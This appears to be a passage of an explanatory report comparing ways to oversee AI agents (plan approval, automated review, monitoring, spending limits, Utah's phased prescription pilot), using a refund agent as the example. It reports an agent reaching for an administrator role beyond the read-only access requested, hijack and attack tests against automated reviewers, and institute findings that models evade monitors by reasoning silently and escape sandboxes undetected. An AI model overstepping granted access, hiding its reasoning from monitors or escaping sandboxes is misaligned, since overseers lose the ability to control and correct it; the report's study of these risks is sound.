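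Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions, according to Anthropic. The 39% is good evidence that many users read plans, since people who approved plans automatically would reject hardly any. But it does not show that they notice harmful steps, since some rejections are a matter of taste. Users who want to see a plan first may also be more careful than average.

The 3% refusal rate is weak evidence of inattention, because users who read every prompt carefully would also refuse 3% if that were the share of unwanted commands. Anthropic's testers refused only 14% of clearly dangerous commands, which is stronger evidence. No one appears to have published the same test for plans, so the share of harmful plans that users catch is unknown. A researcher could measure it by inserting a harmful step into some plans and counting how many people object. Users plausibly pay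 more attention to a plan, because it arrives once, while they are still thinking about the task, whereas single prompts keep interrupting other work.

The agent may also depart from a plan after a person approves it. If it misreads a column and refunds $600 to each kettle buyer, the manager's careful check of the list won't help. Software can prevent this by allowing only the listed refunds at the listed amounts and stopping the agent if it tries anything else.

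Some agents also stop to ask questions even when no rule requires it. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to seek approval in 11%. These questions use people's time when the agent is unsure, but they don't protect against mistakes when the agent is wrong and confident.

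### Automated review with people as a fallback

An automated reviewer can check every action without getting tired. A reviewer for the refund agent could compare each proposed refund with the order, the complaint and the shop's policy. It would block a $900 refund on a $60 kettle and send doubtful cases to an employee.

Automated review has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced it was extending the default to most Claude apps. Users can switch back to manual approval, and administrators can turn the feature off for a whole organisation.

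The reviewer is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewer detected the mismatch. A tired employee could easily have missed it, since either role would have given access to the records.

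The change saves a lot of waiting. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. That figure doesn't measure how much more work people finish.

The safety evidence is encouraging but comes mostly from tests that Anthropic ran or paid for. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, far more than the testers themselves blocked. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems, then built attack sets to find the reviewer's weaknesses. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than normal use, so 7% is not an estimate of what the reviewer misses in practice.

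In another evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded with the automated reviewer on. But even with permission checks off, attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer added.

Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes production changes, and an engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live systems, according to Vorwerck.

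A person is a useful fallback only if they judge difficult cases well. In Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer flagged every case of overreach, and participants approved almost half anyway. A shop that sends doubtful refunds to an employee should therefore include the reason for the doubt, such as "the customer paid $60". It could also have the software refuse the clearest violations without asking anyone.

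### Monitoring with the power to stop

Monitoring does not delay the agent, so it appeals to firms that want speed. It works best when harm builds up slowly or a mistake repeats. If the refund agent handles 50 requests an hour and starts paying the wrong customers, an employee who notices after 30 minutes is too late to stop the first 25 refunds, which total $1,500 at $60 each, but can still prevent the next 25.

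Since people are bad at watching reliable machines, firms often have an AI model monitor agents instead. Developers typically have one advanced AI agent check another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The monitor reads the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes down while planning them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that a warning can trigger either an automated safeguard or a human review.

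In December 2026 the institute reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that they had expected some of these properties to weaken more slowly.

Models can now do harder work without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors that read this reasoning with less to check. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

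The institute also told models to try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that had access only to its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

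These results are little evidence about a refund agent's honest mistakes, because the models were following instructions to escape. They matter more for firms that plan to replace approval with monitoring for years. A monitor that works well with this year's model may miss more with the next one, so a firm should test it again whenever the model changes. The findings also don't justify going back to approval prompts, because a person who sees one short prompt usually has less information about what the agent is doing than a monitor that reads everything.

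### Limits and reversible actions

Fixed limits work even when no one notices a problem. If the shop's payment software blocks any refund larger than the price paid, the agent can't refund $900 on a $60 kettle. The rule takes no staff time and stops every mistake of that kind, but it doesn't stop a $60 refund to the wrong customer.

A daily cap limits how much money an agent's mistakes can cost. Suppose refunds under $100 normally total about $15,000 a day, and the shop stops its agent at $17,000. Even if every refund that day were wrong, the shop would lose no more than $17,000. An owner who knows the largest possible loss in advance may be more willing to let an agent act alone. Consistent with this, firms in EY's survey that had monitoring, detection and recovery in place were more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval. However, a cap that is too low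 would stop the agent on busy days, such as after a recall.

The shop can also make refunds reversible by holding them overnight. The agent decides immediately, but the payment system waits until morning to send the money. Before then, an employee can check the day's totals and a few unusual cases, and cancel any mistakes. Customers wait a little longer, but nobody has to approve each refund. A short delay on outgoing emails would work the same way.

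Some actions can't be made reversible. Once the agent has emailed customer data to a stranger, the shop can't get it back. The best protection in such cases is to keep the data out of the agent's reach. Willison prefers this approach for coding agents and wants to run them without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This limits what an agent can do. For example, a refund agent that can't see customers' addresses can't help with a missing parcel.

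### Phasing out approval: Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether human approval can be a temporary stage. State and federal laws do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements for the health technology company Doctronic, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Patients ask Doctronic's system to renew an existing prescription and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system may not handle controlled substances, change a dose or start a new treatment.

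The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the review rules. Legion Health, a second company, renews psychiatric medicines under similar stages, but the Utah Department of Commerce also requires Legion's system to agree with physicians at a set rate before review is relaxed. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure but doesn't give a pass mark.

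| Stage | How physicians review renewals | Agreement required of Legion |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 (patients for Doctronic, requests for Legion) | Approve each one before the pharmacy receives it | Over 98% |
| Next 1,000 | Review each one afterwards | Over 99% |
| After that | Review a monthly sample, 5–10% for Doctronic | No figure given |

Medical Economics (2026) describes Doctronic's first threshold differently, as 250 decisions in each class of drug.

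Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians immediately agreed with 91% of the recommendations. In most of the remaining cases, a second physician thought the renewal was appropriate, which raised agreement to 97%.

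Out of every 100 requests, Legion's system recommended renewing 72, and neither physician supported about two of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28, and physicians considered about nine of those escalations overly cautious. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage, which the system would not pass with an agreement rate of 91% or even 97%.

These numbers come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated after about three months that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

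An agreement rate can also rise because physicians get used to the system and stop checking carefully, which could push the rate past a 98% threshold even if the system has not improved. Planting some unsuitable renewals among the real ones would test whether physicians are still checking carefully.

Even careful review of 250 cases will probably miss rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, reviewers would have a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250 and a 29% chance of seeing none in the first 1,250. They can detect frequent errors in the early stages, but they can't establish that the system is almost never wrong.

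The physicians' approval helped keep the system in use. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, saying that a licensed physician was reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This is one of the clearest cases of an approval requirement set by a government allowing an AI system to operate where the law would otherwise have barred it.

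By October, four companies had pilots and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Michelle Mello, a professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, thinks most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot are low risk, but warns that one approved use of AI in health care can quickly lead to many more. Doctronic already hopes to add medicines, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. If it did, results from the cautious version would be a poor guide to the new one, so a sensible rule would restart the count after any large change.

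The shop could phase out approval too, but it should not copy Utah's numbers. At 400 requests a day, its agent would pass 250 before the end of the first day. A better method starts from the error rate the shop can accept:

checks needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

If 300 careful checks find no mistakes, the shop can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 checks without a mistake, or about 25 hours of work over seven and a half days. That is little work if the shop can then drop approval. But these figures assume the employee catches every mistake. If the employee catches only 14%, the shop would need more than 21,000 checks to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

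### Should the law require approval of every action?

Anthropic argues that requiring human approval for every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety. More broadly, it thinks it is too early for laws to prescribe how people should supervise agents, and wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in when needed.

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about people giving up control. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue against building agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

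Anthropic has the better data, but it also sells agents, and its data come largely from software work. It acknowledges that the move from approval to monitoring may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking an agent's work requires as much expertise as doing it. Medicine is probably one of them. Researchers at Hugging Face wrote the 2025 paper. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models that also distributes tools for building agents, so it had no obvious commercial reason to discourage them. The paper bases its case on a review of products and research, and does not measure how much harm agents cause at different levels of autonomy.

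Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control, and Anthropic also wants people to be able to intervene, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. People can keep some control without approving every step. For example, a refund agent with three tools, a $100 limit and an overnight hold would be semi-autonomous even if nobody approved its small refunds.

The disagreement is sharper over coding agents, which constantly write and run their own code. With automated review, a model's judgment decides much of what such an agent may do. People who trust that judgment will consider it an adequate constraint, while others will want fixed limits or human review. The UK institute's findings are a reason for some caution, since Anthropic's alternative to approval depends on people being able to tell what an agent is doing. But the findings don't justify requiring approval of every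 action, because testers who could reject each action let most dangerous commands through.

### The designs applied to the refund agent

| Design | What it asks of staff | What it is likely to catch | Likely effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above $100 | Approve about 20 refunds a day | Large mistakes, but not small ones that add up | Removes most of the delay |
| Approval of a plan | Check the list before a bulk refund | A wrong list or total, but not a slip in carrying it out | Helps with recalls, but not with single complaints |
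| Automated review | Decide doubtful cases | Refunds that conflict with the order or policy | Saves the most time, if the owner trusts the reviewer |
| Monitoring | Watch for problems and stop the agent | Repeated mistakes, after the first few | Adds no delay, but may not reassure a cautious owner |
| Limits and overnight holds | Set the rules and check unusual cases | Anything over a limit, and mistakes found before payment | Lets the owner know the largest loss in advance |
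| Phased approval | Check thousands of refunds at first, then a sample | Common mistakes, but few rare ones | Slows the start, then allows more authority |
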